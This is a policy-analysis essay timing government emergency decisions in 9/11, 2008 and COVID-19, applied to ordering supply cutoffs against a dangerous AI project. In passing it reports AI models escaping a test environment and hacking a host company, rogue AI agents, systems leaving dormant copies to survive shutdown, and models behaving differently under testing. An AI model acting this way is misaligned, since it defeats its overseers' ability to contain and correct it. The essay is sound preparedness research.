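# How long governments take to order drastic measures against unfamiliar threats, and what that implies for cutting off an AI project

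## What is timed: from a first warning to a binding order

Governments can impose large losses at short notice on people who have broken no law. They have grounded fleets of aircraft, closed banks and halted research because officials judged a danger too serious to leave alone. Some of these orders came within hours, while others came months or years after officials were first warned. Advanced AI poses the same problem in an unfamiliar form. Suppose officials received evidence that an AI project, meaning a company or state laboratory that trains or runs a powerful system, was becoming dangerous, and informed people disagreed about what the evidence meant. How long would it take for an order to stop the project's supplies?

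A supply cutoff is an order that stops a project from obtaining chips, computing services, electricity or equipment. It is one kind of drastic measure, meaning any order that imposes large, immediate burdens on people or firms without proof that they have broken a law. A utility or cloud company can carry out a cutoff even if the project refuses to obey an order to stop, or if its managers have lost control of the system they built. The decision time to be estimated runs from a stated starting event to a legally binding order. Requests, voluntary pledges and a company's own decision to pause do not end it.

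### Five stages

A warning passes through five stages on its way to becoming an order. The first is the sign, when a system does something in a test or in ordinary use that would alarm a careful observer. Delay arises here because nobody is looking. In July 2026, models that the American developer OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, OpenAI apparently did not know what its models had done until roughly a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack in public.

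Next, someone able to act has to hear of the sign. An engineer who sees it is usually several steps away from any official with authority, and confidentiality agreements, fear of losing a job, company lawyers weighing disclosure, or not knowing whom to call can slow or stop the news. CNAS points out that American policymakers often learn of serious incidents only because a company volunteers the information. In the same publication, Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research adds that companies feel more pressure to disclose when an incident has hurt outsiders, so one confined to a laboratory's own systems can stay hidden.

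Then officials have to accept the warning, and disputed evidence delays this step the most. The developer may call the episode an artefact of the test. Outside experts may have seen only part of the data, and may disagree about that part. Even when an attack is in plain view, it can be unclear who or what is responsible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, from the research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need.

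The fourth stage is a search for a legal power that fits. US law offers several, some much faster than others, and lawyers have to check whether each one covers the supplier in question and would survive a lawsuit. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe another RAND exercise, about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most mental work). Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a decisive lead wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes.

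The last step is to draft and sign the order. The text has to name the firms and the goods, set a date, and perhaps exempt a hospital that rents space in the same data centre. Other departments will want to read it. This could take an afternoon if there is a template on file, but without one the exemptions alone could take weeks.

These stages can overlap. Lawyers can draft the order while scientists are still arguing, which saves most of the time the last two stages would otherwise take. The process can also reverse, as when a second test finds nothing and officials who had accepted the warning start to doubt it.

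### Two starting points

The same decision can look quick or slow depending on when the count starts. Time from first warning starts when the first specific warning reaches officials who can act. Time from trigger event starts with the event that made action politically possible. An invented case shows how much the two can differ.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February, year one | A model under test copies part of itself to an outside server. An engineer notices. |
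| 3 March, year one | The engineer's memo, with logs, reaches an official whose department can issue an order. The developer blames a configuration error. |
| September, year one | Government testers repeat the experiment and get a mixed result. |
| 30 April, year two | Agents running on the same model knock out a regional payments network for nine hours. |
| 3 May, year two | A minister signs an order to the project's cloud provider, chip suppliers and electricity company. |
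| 24 May, year two | The last of the project's machines stop. |

The government took three days to issue the order if the count starts at the payments failure, and fourteen months if it starts at the memo. Both figures are correct, but a press office would choose the first and a commission of inquiry the second.

The fourteen-month count is the relevant one when the evidence is still in dispute. The three-day count measures how quickly the government acts once the dispute is over, which is useful to know but of little help in forecasting a case where no payments network has failed yet. Neither count includes the three weeks between 10 February and 3 March, when the engineer knew and the government did not. This omission matters when comparing countries, because a state that hears of dangers late can still have a short decision time.

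Hindsight also distorts both starting points. Investigators pick the first warning afterwards, from a pile of memos most of which were probably wrong, and picking an earlier, vaguer memo makes the measured delay longer. The problem is worse for trigger events, because people call an event a trigger only when an order followed it. Shocks that led to no order are left out, so times measured from trigger events will make governments look faster than they are likely to be after the next shock.

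### An order and its effect

In the invented case, the machines ran for another three weeks after the minister signed the order. Decision time excludes this delay. Its length depends on which supply the order cuts.

An AI project has to keep buying four things: specialised chips, cloud computing, electricity and maintenance. Nvidia is the leading designer of the chips, though Google and Amazon also design their own, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC is the main manufacturer. Many projects rent much of their capacity as cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle or smaller specialists such as CoreWeave. Electricity comes from a local utility or from on-site generators, which need fuel from another supplier. Server makers and contractors provide maintenance, including spare parts, cooling, network equipment and technicians. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*,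 gives a similar list of what an out-of-control system would need to survive: data centres, networks, power, factories and, in the long run, robots. Nearly all the sellers are private. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, estimate that the United States has 74.4 percent of the world's computing capacity and that almost 94 percent of that is privately owned, so a cutoff there mostly means instructing companies.

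A cloud provider can suspend an account within hours, but a project with capacity at several providers, or abroad, would lose only part of it. Cutting the electricity to a site without its own generators works at once, but it also cuts off everyone else there. A ban on chip sales doesn't affect chips already installed. It does stop growth, probably fairly soon, because chip production was already limiting new computing capacity in May 2026, according to CNAS, and few buyers can have large stocks. A maintenance ban is slower still, because machines fail a few at a time. An order signed in three days that covered only chips and spare parts might leave a dangerous system running for months.

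Even a complete shutdown may not end the threat. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it, because a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when the restrictions are lifted.

### Why a new kind of threat is harder

When prices on US stock exchanges fall by a set percentage, trading halts. A nuclear reactor shuts itself down when its instruments pass a set limit. In both cases people agreed on the thresholds years earlier, so they finished the third, fourth and fifth stages before the emergency began. Gruetzemacher wants similar circuit-breakers for accidents involving AI. He does not think they suit a system that is actively resisting control, for which he recommends deliberate, authorised escalation. A project suspected of building such a system would therefore go through this slower process.

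There is no agreed threshold for acting on an unfamiliar danger. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran three tabletop exercises (role-played crises in which participants choose responses) in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Lacking clear triggers for a national crisis, the players spent time debating what they were facing. They could not check the model's risks independently and had to rely on the developer's account. Two-turn games can't measure real delays, but the players were the kind of officials who would attend the real meeting, and they got stuck at the third stage.

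Researchers have started to propose thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scale of warning levels, in which level 2 covers isolated incidents and level 5 covers a fundamental failure of control mechanisms. The descriptions first mention measurable harm at level 4, so an official who waited for that level would be waiting for something close to a trigger event.

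There may also be no agency that is clearly responsible. Bank supervisors handle failing banks and health departments handle outbreaks, but a model that could help to write cyberweapons, design a pathogen or speed up the development of its own successors could fall to half a dozen departments, and each can reasonably assume that another is handling it. Officials have not rehearsed a plan either. China has gone further, at least in its written plans. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, and the authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. The guide settles some questions beforehand, but it does not show that anyone would act on it quickly.

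An unfamiliar threat does not always slow a government down. A catastrophe that everyone can see may settle the third stage by itself. The difficulty is greatest when the threat is new and the only evidence so far is test results.

### How ready the United States is

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how US federal officials would find out about three hypothetical emergencies and what they could do about them. In the first, an AI system escapes control after its developer uses it to automate AI research. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model. In the third, a publicly released model helps people make biological weapons. The paper divides the work into detection, escalation and response. Detection and escalation cover roughly the first three of the five stages, and response covers the other two plus the time an order needs to take effect.

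They found gaps in all three. An executive order by President Biden, then in force, required developers of the most capable models to report the results of safety tests. The requirement did not cover an alarming ability that an engineer noticed during development, outside any formal test, and a company that did report might not have had to do anything further. A junior official who received such a report might not know where to send it. A senior official might dismiss it, not seeing why software that speeds up AI research was a matter of national security. Officials had only recently begun to think about many of the scenarios.

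By contrast, Wasil and colleagues set a demanding timetable. In the first scenario, they want the government to halt the dangerous system's development, secure its files and convene experts within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. They think officials might have only days or weeks to respond effectively, and in their story the system goes from research assistant to far beyond the best human scientists in a few days to a few months. That speed is a contested assumption. Their list of gaps depends on it much less, since it follows from who had to report what to whom. The study didn't time anything, though, so it can show where a warning would be held up but not for how long.

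A year later, the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) looked at governments and developers generally, focusing on the danger of an autonomous AI system that human oversight fails to constrain. It found no common framework for analysing such cases and no consensus on which abilities or warning signs matter most. Detection rested mainly on the developers' own tests, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Most important for decision time, there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response.

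President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, so that part of the 2024 study is out of date. Rehearsals have begun outside government. Girven, writing about RAND's programme, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine AGI crisis scenarios by October 2025, for a total of more than 1,400 player-hours. A month later Egan and colleagues still judged the government's position insufficient, with technical expertise concentrated in a handful of companies. They asked for contingency plans, regular exercises and a lead agency, and proposed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main pool of technical expertise on AI, for that role. By CNAS's figures, the center was running on about $10 million a year in July 2026, compared with roughly $88 million for its British counterpart.

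In June 2026 Trump signed an order that comes closer to a threshold. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Hickok (2026) criticises the scheme's secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explaining that the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. The benchmark measures only a model's abilities in cyberattack and defence, and the scheme is voluntary. It also says that nothing in it should be read as a basis for compulsory licensing, a clause that National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* lists among the order's main features. A model that crosses the threshold is examined, but this does not start a process that ends in a cutoff. By September the White House had not published the testing framework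 it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The government has since returned to the question Wasil and his co-authors raised. On 4 October 2026 Trump confirmed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its charter covers how the government learns of AI incidents and how it could respond better under its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton said the group has 120 days to report, which gives it until the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

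## Decisions after a sudden shock: 11 September 2001 and the 2008 bank failures

Some of the US government's quickest drastic orders followed shocks that nobody could dispute. On 11 September 2001 members of al Qaeda, the Islamist network that Osama bin Laden ran from Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners and crashed three of them into buildings. About an hour after the first crash, a single manager ordered every aircraft over the country to land. Seven years later the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on a Monday, and on the Tuesday the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to keep an insurance company from failing. Commissions of inquiry studied both disasters, so the decisions can be timed both from the shock and from the warnings before it.

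### An hour on 11 September

The trigger event in the table below is the first crash, at 8:46 in the morning. The first warning is a memo of 25 January 2001, five days after George W. Bush became president. In it, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, urgently requested a cabinet-level review of al Qaeda. Other starting points are defensible. For example, President Clinton received a brief in December 1998 about a possible al Qaeda hijacking, and counting from then would add more than two years to every figure in the last column.

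| Step | Date | After the first crash | After Clarke's memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide ban on take-offs | 11 September 2001, 9:25 am | 38 minutes | 229 days |
| Order for all aircraft to land | 11 September, soon after 9:42 am | about an hour | 229 days |
| Vice president's permission to shoot down a hijacked airliner | 11 September, 10:10 to 10:15 am | under an hour and a half | 229 days |
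| Bush signs the authorization of military force | 18 September | 7 days | 236 days |
| War in Afghanistan begins | 7 October | 26 days | 255 days |
| Bush signs the Patriot Act | 26 October | 45 days | 274 days |

The first two orders came from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, follows that morning almost minute by minute. Controllers in Boston realised at about 8:25 that hijackers had taken American Airlines flight 11, and at 8:28 they told the FAA's national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia. When the plane hit the north tower of the World Trade Center 18 minutes later, nobody had yet stopped other flights from taking off. The FAA and the military had a joint procedure, but it was designed for hijackings in which the plane was easy to identify, there was time to consult both chains of command, and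 the hijackers wanted to land somewhere.

At about 8:55 a New York manager tried to report a second hijacking to regional managers, who refused to be disturbed because they were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably the first one. The second plane hit the south tower at 9:03. People then began to act within their own authority. Boston's air traffic center stopped departures from airports in its area, and New York's closed its airspace by 9:05. American Airlines grounded its whole fleet between 9:05 and 9:10, and United followed.

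The national orders came from the FAA's Command Center. A manager there asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted to stop all take-offs in the country, and the Command Center gave the order at 9:25, while executives were still discussing the question. At 9:42 its staff learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager, then ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. No one had ever given such an order, and the 9/11 Commission's account mentions no approval from above. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. The Commission's staff told a hearing in June 2004 that the FAA was responsible by law for the safety and security of civil aviation. The Command Center ran the daily traffic.

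The ban on take-offs came 57 minutes after the 8:28 call, and the landing order came at least 74 minutes after it. Each wider order followed a new crash.

Military planners had understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could give permission to shoot at an airliner. At 9:36 controllers in Cleveland, who were tracking the fourth hijacked plane, United 93, asked whether anyone had requested fighters. The Command Center answered that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later it raised the matter with headquarters, where an official replied, "Oh, God, I don't know." Nobody at headquarters ever made the request. United 93 crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, after its passengers had attacked the hijackers.

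Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to engage some minutes after that crash, believing that the plane was still on its way to Washington. He relied on an earlier conversation with Bush, who confirmed the decision by 10:20. The message reached the air defence sector at 10:31, but officers there were unsure how pilots should act on it and did not pass it on. Meanwhile, other fighters from Andrews Air Force Base were flying with permission to fire at their pilots' discretion. Their instructions had come by telephone through the Secret Service, and neither Bush nor Cheney knew that they were in the air.

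Much of what these people heard was false. The military sent fighters from Langley Air Force Base to intercept American 11 more than half an hour after that plane had hit the tower. At about 10:30 Cheney again told the military to "take out" an approaching aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. Sliney also had poor information, but a mistaken landing order strands passengers in the wrong city, while a mistaken shootdown kills them. The FAA could also reverse its order, and it reopened the airspace two days later. A supply cutoff is more like the landing order because it can be reversed, provided that restoring the supply restores the business.

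### The weeks after the attack

Some drastic measures needed no new law. On the day of the attacks, immigration agents began arresting people they encountered while following up FBI leads, for visa and similar violations. The "Wartime" chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report puts the total at 768 "special interest" detainees. Attorney General John Ashcroft ordered closed hearings and had government lawyers oppose bail until the FBI and other agencies had cleared each person of terrorist links, which took about 80 days on average. When the Commission asked what the programme had achieved against terrorism, the Justice Department cited six people, two of them with direct links to a terrorist organisation. Officials had used immigration law because it was already available, but it was poorly suited to finding terrorists.

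The war took longer because the armed forces had no suitable plan for eliminating al Qaeda in Afghanistan, as General Tommy Franks, who commanded US forces in the region, told the Commission. Bush asked for one on 13 September. Planners adapted an existing set of strike options and added ground troops, and on 17 September Bush assigned the first tasks. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had warned on the evening of the attacks that major strikes might take up to 60 days to assemble, but the bombing began after 26 days.

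Congress moved faster than the military. On 14 September it passed a short resolution letting the president use force against those he determined to be behind the attacks and anyone who had sheltered them. One member of the House voted no. Bush signed it on 18 September. The Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers and let intelligence officers and criminal investigators share information, took until 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. An early version had existed within a week, and most of the remaining time went to negotiation.

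### The warnings that came first

Clarke wanted the Principals Committee, the cabinet members responsible for national security, to decide whether al Qaeda was "a first order threat" or a modest worry that alarmists had exaggerated. The committee first met on al Qaeda on 4 September, 222 days after his memo and a week before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission points out that the committee had met often in the meantime on Russia, the Persian Gulf and the Middle East peace process. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had wanted the departments' deputy heads to work out a policy for the whole region first. The deputies discussed al Qaeda in April and received a draft presidential directive in June. Over the summer they argued about an armed drone, including whether the CIA or the Air Force should pay about $3 million for each one that crashed.

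The principals approved the directive on 4 September with little discussion. It called for eliminating al Qaeda as a threat, and Rice had told Bush to expect this to take about three years. They did not use the armed drone because it wasn't ready. On 10 September the deputies agreed on steps for dealing with the Taliban, the movement that governed Afghanistan and sheltered bin Laden. An envoy would give them a last chance, then the United States would add covert aid to their opponents, and it would try to topple them only if that failed. The government had accepted the warning by then, but its plan still contained no drastic measure.

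The president's daily intelligence brief carried more than 40 items related to bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*. The 6 August item, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", was the first that year about an attack inside the country. It mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, and recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York. White House staff held no meeting in response.

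People still disagree about whether the August brief should have prompted an order. Bush told the Commission that it was historical. Rice insisted in public testimony that it was not a real warning, and several commissioners seemed to disagree (National Security Archive, 2004). The brief would have been a poor basis for grounding flights, because it gave no date, place or method and most of that summer's intelligence pointed to targets overseas. Stricter passenger checks would have been far less disruptive. The FAA had the power to require them but did not use it in the months before the attacks, though it later stopped all air traffic in an hour. None of the few security directives it issued that summer tightened security at checkpoints or on board.

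The same stream of intelligence did lead to disruptive action abroad. In June the US military raised the alert for its troops in six countries to the highest level, the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, and the embassy in Yemen closed. Clarke's deputy, Roger Cressey, attributed the contrast to agencies working overseas having a "playbook" for such threats, while domestic agencies had none and received no instructions. On 5 July officials from several domestic agencies left a briefing on the threat believing that they could not send warnings to their own field offices. Reports about overseas threats were also more specific about places, so the playbook doesn't fully explain the contrast.

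American policy toward Pakistan also changed after the attacks. Clarke had urged the White House to demand of Pakistan before an attack what it would certainly demand after one, but his superiors declined to put terrorism ahead of every other issue in relations with the country. On 13 September, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage presented seven demands, including a halt to fuel shipments to the Taliban. That afternoon, Secretary of State Colin Powell announced that Pakistan's president had agreed to all the American requests.

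Even visible damage did not always bring a response. In October 2000 suicide bombers blew a hole in the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen, killing 17 sailors. The CIA's preliminary judgment blamed al Qaeda, but in March 2001 the agency still lacked conclusive information about who had directed the attack. Neither Clinton nor Bush retaliated, and by 2001 the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, considered the matter "stale". This is a censored case, because no order had come when observation ended, and the delay is known only to have been at least eleven months. On the afternoon of 11 September, the CIA's director told Bush that the agency was still assessing who was responsible, though early signs pointed to al Qaeda. That evening Bush and a small group of advisers were already discussing whom to strike. The evidence that day was hardly better than it had been after the Cole attack, but more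 than a hundred times as many people had died.

The people involved named some of the obstacles to acting earlier against al Qaeda. Before September 2001, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and the 9/11 Commission found no major opinion poll from 2000 or early 2001 with a question about terrorism. Bush said that invading Afghanistan without another attack would have struck many people as an extreme act of unilateralism. Clarke's note to Rice on 4 September described two schools of thought, one that saw al Qaeda as a nuisance and one that saw it as the leading edge of a much larger movement. The Commission's chapter *Foresight — and Hindsight* notes that nobody brought this disagreement into the open by asking for a formal national estimate. An estimate might not have settled it, but the two sides would have had to argue in front of people who could act.

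### From August 2007 to the Bear Stearns weekend

The trouble that led to the 2008 bank failures was public long before they happened. Banks had packaged risky American home loans into securities and sold them around the world, and in 2007 the loans began to fail. Two hedge funds belonging to the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed that July. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer put a price on the mortgage securities in them. *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel, 2009), an account by the Treasury's former assistant secretary for economic policy, also dates the start of the disruption to August 2007. Officials could read about the trouble in the newspapers and did not need a secret warning, but they disagreed about how far it would spread.

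| Step | Date | After the nearest shock | After 9 August 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-backed sale of Bear Stearns | 16 March 2008 | 3 days after Bear said it was out of cash | 220 days |
| Regulator takes over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 7 September | no single shock | 395 days |
| Fed loan to the insurer AIG | 16 September | 1 day after Lehman's bankruptcy | 404 days |
| Ban on short selling of financial shares | 18 September | 3 days after Lehman | 406 days |
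| Treasury guarantee for money market funds | 19 September | 4 days after Lehman | 407 days |
| Bush signs the $700 billion bailout law | 3 October | 18 days after Lehman | 421 days |
| Treasury announces purchases of bank shares | 14 October | 29 days after Lehman | 432 days |

Bear Stearns had never recovered from the failure of its funds, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described further setbacks in the second half of 2007. On the evening of Thursday 13 March 2008 the firm told officials that it did not have the cash to open on Friday. The Fed lent it enough to reach the weekend. On Sunday JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it for $2 a share, later raised to $10, with the Fed financing about $30 billion of its assets.

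The Fed could do this because a 1932 clause let it lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". It had made no such loan since the Depression, but it did not need to ask Congress. The decision took three days, or seven months counting from BNP Paribas.

In July the shock threatened to reach Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed about half of American home loans. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress on Sunday 13 July for the power to support them with public money. Congress added this power to a housing bill it had been working on for months, and Bush signed the bill on 30 July. When the companies' condition worsened, the government could act without a new vote. On 7 September their regulator took control of both and dismissed their chief executives, and the Treasury promised up to $100 billion of support for each.

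### September 2008

*Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-To-Fail" Financial Institutions* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff, 2010) treats these interventions as a series, running from Bear Stearns to the support of the largest banks. Partway through the series, officials did not rescue Lehman Brothers. They looked for a buyer over the weekend of 13 and 14 September but did not find one, and the firm filed for bankruptcy early on Monday. On Tuesday the Fed again used its 1932 clause, this time to lend to AIG in return for a stake of almost 80 percent.

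Fed and Treasury officials said afterwards that they could not legally have saved Lehman because it had too little collateral to back a loan. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission was unconvinced and concluded that the government's inconsistent handling of financial firms had added to the panic. Lehman is a caution for anyone estimating delays, because the same officials held the same power in the same week and used it to rescue AIG but not Lehman.

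Lehman's failure set off a run on money market funds, which millions of people treated like bank accounts. Firms that borrowed from those funds to pay everyday bills could no longer do so, and Swagel says this freeze in short-term lending drove the Treasury to go to Congress. Officials also used powers they already had. On 18 September the Securities and Exchange Commission banned short selling, which means betting on a fall in price, in the shares of about 800 financial companies. The next day the Treasury guaranteed money market funds with up to $50 billion from a fund that Congress had created in 1934 to stabilise the dollar.

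The ban on short selling is the 2008 measure most like a supply cutoff, since it stopped a lawful business overnight. Most of the others gave companies money, which is easier to do quickly when a firm is begging for help. Shareholders in Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and AIG lost nearly everything, but by then refusing the government's terms would have ruined them too. A profitable AI developer would fight an order that a failing bank would accept. A government would therefore probably need longer than the times in the table to act against a target with money, lawyers and a reason to resist.

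The bailout request went to congressional leaders on the evening of 18 September, and a three-page draft followed on 20 September. It asked for $700 billion to buy banks' troubled mortgage assets and barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Members of both parties objected, and on 29 September the House rejected a longer version by 228 votes to 205. American share prices fell by about 9 percent that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October, and the House accepted it two days later by 263 to 171. Bush signed it the same afternoon. Congress had added controls that the Treasury had left out, including the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored how the money was spent and reviewed the first six months in *Assessing Treasury's Strategy* (2009).

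The Treasury then changed its mind about how to use the money. Baily and Litan (2008), writing soon after the law passed, noticed that it also allowed the government to buy securities directly from banks to strengthen their capital, which absorbs losses. They thought this might work better than buying bad assets. On 13 October Paulson called in the heads of nine large banks and pressed them to accept government investment, including some who said they did not need it. He announced the programme, worth up to $250 billion, the next day. If Congress had defined the permitted purchases more narrowly, the Treasury would have needed another law to make this switch.

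### The "break the glass" plan

The Treasury had considered these options months earlier. It had first responded to the credit trouble by trying to persuade banks to cooperate. One joint scheme collapsed because the banks disagreed about prices and doubted that it could work, according to a discussion draft published by Brookings (2018). Paulson concluded that persuasion had limits, and that the Treasury had neither the legal authority nor the money to handle a crisis affecting the whole system. In February 2008 he asked his staff to work through the options with the Fed.

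Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote up the results in April as the "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan". Bank Director's *Break the Glass* explains that the name refers to a fire alarm behind glass, because the two men meant the plan only for an emergency. Its four main options were for the government to buy troubled mortgage securities, insure them against further losses, buy shares in the banks, or refinance home loans on a large scale. Paulson took the plan to the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, that month, but it went unused until September.

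How much time did it save? There are three intervals in which it could have helped.

- *From Lehman's failure to the draft law, five days.* The main proposal, to buy mortgage assets, came straight from the plan, so the Treasury did not have to start its analysis from nothing. But Paulson's request over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in July had gone from alarm to announcement within a few days, without a comparable plan on the shelf. The saving here was probably a few days at most.
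- *From the first approach to Congress to signature, fifteen days.* The plan saved nothing. Its existence did not oblige any member of Congress to vote for it, and the bill that went to the Capitol still lacked the safeguards that members wanted.
- *From signature to the purchase of bank shares, eleven days.* The plan listed share purchases as an alternative, so officials changing course already knew the arguments for it. They still had to settle the price and the terms, and that work filled most of the time.

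Without the plan, the 29 days between Lehman's failure and the bank programme would probably have been three days to two weeks longer, though this is a guess. The upper figure assumes that the Treasury would have been slow to think of buying shares, even though outside economists were publicly recommending it. The plan might have saved more time if Congress had granted the authority in advance, as it did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The July request for that authority took 17 days, but this was before the emergency, so in September the government could act over a weekend.

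The Treasury had a reason not to ask Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars in the spring. A public request would have shown investors how worried officials were, and might have caused the run it was meant to prevent. A refusal would have been worse. A government would face the same difficulty if it asked its legislature for power to shut down AI projects while assuring the public that they were safe.

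A good plan can also go unused for a long time until someone is willing to adopt it. The Treasury designed a scheme to prevent foreclosures in October 2007. A refined version took effect in March 2009, after a change of president.

### How long emergency statutes take

The timing of the several laws that followed the two crises roughly shows how long Congress needs to act when everybody agrees that something terrible has happened. Most counts below start from the attacks or from Lehman's bankruptcy, but the housing law's count starts from Paulson's request because no single event prompted that law.

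| Law | Main effect | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | war powers | 18 September 2001 | 7 |
| Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act | aid to airlines, compensation for victims | 22 September 2001 | 11 |
| Housing and Economic Recovery Act | power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 30 July 2008 | 17 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | $700 billion bailout | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
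| Patriot Act | surveillance, information sharing | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | federal airport screeners | 19 November 2001 | 69 |
| Homeland Security Act | a new cabinet department | 25 November 2002 | 440 |

The first five laws took between one and six and a half weeks. The quick ones each did one thing, either letting the president use military force or letting the Treasury spend money. The Patriot Act changed many existing laws at once, affecting courts, banks and telephone companies, and each change had its critics. Laws that created new organisations took even longer.

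These figures also cover only laws that passed. If they included failures, such as the rescue for American carmakers that the Senate blocked in December 2008, the range would have no upper limit. Eight days after that vote, Bush lent to General Motors and Chrysler anyway, using money from the October bailout law, which most members who voted for it had understood to be about banks. Bush also acted before Congress did in 2001. Cheney advised him to start with a homeland security office inside the White House and leave the harder job of merging agencies for later. Bush announced the office on 20 September, nine days after the attacks, while Congress took fourteen months to create the department.

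In both crises, presidents and officials first used broad existing powers and asked for new ones only when those were not enough. An AI cutoff would probably follow the same pattern, so its speed would depend heavily on whether an existing power covers the supplier. If none does, the five quickest laws suggest a wait of one to six weeks, and a wait near six weeks seems more likely if the order takes something away from a rich industry.

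That range applies only when a disaster has already persuaded Congress. In these two cases, the housing act of July 2008 came closest to being a law passed on disputed evidence, because the companies' regulator was still saying that they had enough capital. Even then, their share prices had been visibly collapsing, and the bill that carried the new power was already most of the way through Congress.

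## Decisions while evidence builds: the first months of COVID-19

The orders of 2001 and 2008 followed disasters. In early 2020, governments had to decide while the danger from a new coronavirus grew day by day, and no single event settled whether to act. COVID-19 is also an unusually good case for measuring how long governments take to decide, because almost all of them received the same warning within a few days.

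### One warning, six governments

On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people in central China, published a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia with no known cause. The World Health Organization (WHO) later explained that its staff had found the notice on the commission's website, and that Chinese officials first sent details on 3 January. Histories often say instead that China reported the outbreak to the WHO on 31 December. The day before the notice, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, had warned colleagues in an online chat, and the police reprimanded him for it a few days later.

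The notice gave a specific location, but nobody outside China could tell from it whether the disease passed from person to person. On 14 January the WHO was still repeating a Chinese finding that there was no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. Chinese officials confirmed such transmission on 20 January and sealed off Wuhan three days later.

The WHO's expert committee split over the evidence on 22 and 23 January. It met again on 30 January, and the WHO then declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest formal alarm. Outside China, doctors had confirmed fewer than 100 cases, in 18 countries, and no deaths. The declaration was not binding. The committee advised against restricting travel or trade, but by 2 February Italy, the United States and New Zealand had disregarded that advice.

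In the table below, the first warning is the notice of 31 December. The dates of first deaths are those each country knew at the time.

| Government | First bar on arrivals | Days after first warning | First local death | First broad stay-at-home order | Days after first warning | Days after first death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 23 January, Wuhan residents | 23 | 16 February | none in 2020 | – | – |
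| South Korea | 4 February, foreigners from Hubei, Wuhan's province | 35 | 20 February | none in 2020 | – | – |
| Italy | 30 January, flights from China | 30 | 21 February | 9 March | 69 | 17 |
| United States | 31 January, most foreigners from China | 31 | 29 February | 19 March, California only | 79 | 19 |
| New Zealand | 2 February, foreigners from China | 33 | 29 March | 25 March | 85 | 4 days before |
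| United Kingdom | November, travellers from Denmark | more than 300 | 5 March | 26 March | 86 | 21 |

The last column depends on which deaths doctors could identify at the time. Tests on stored samples later revealed earlier COVID-19 deaths, in Britain on 30 January and in California on 6 February. Counted from those deaths, the British delay is 56 days instead of 21, and the Californian delay is 42 days instead of 19.

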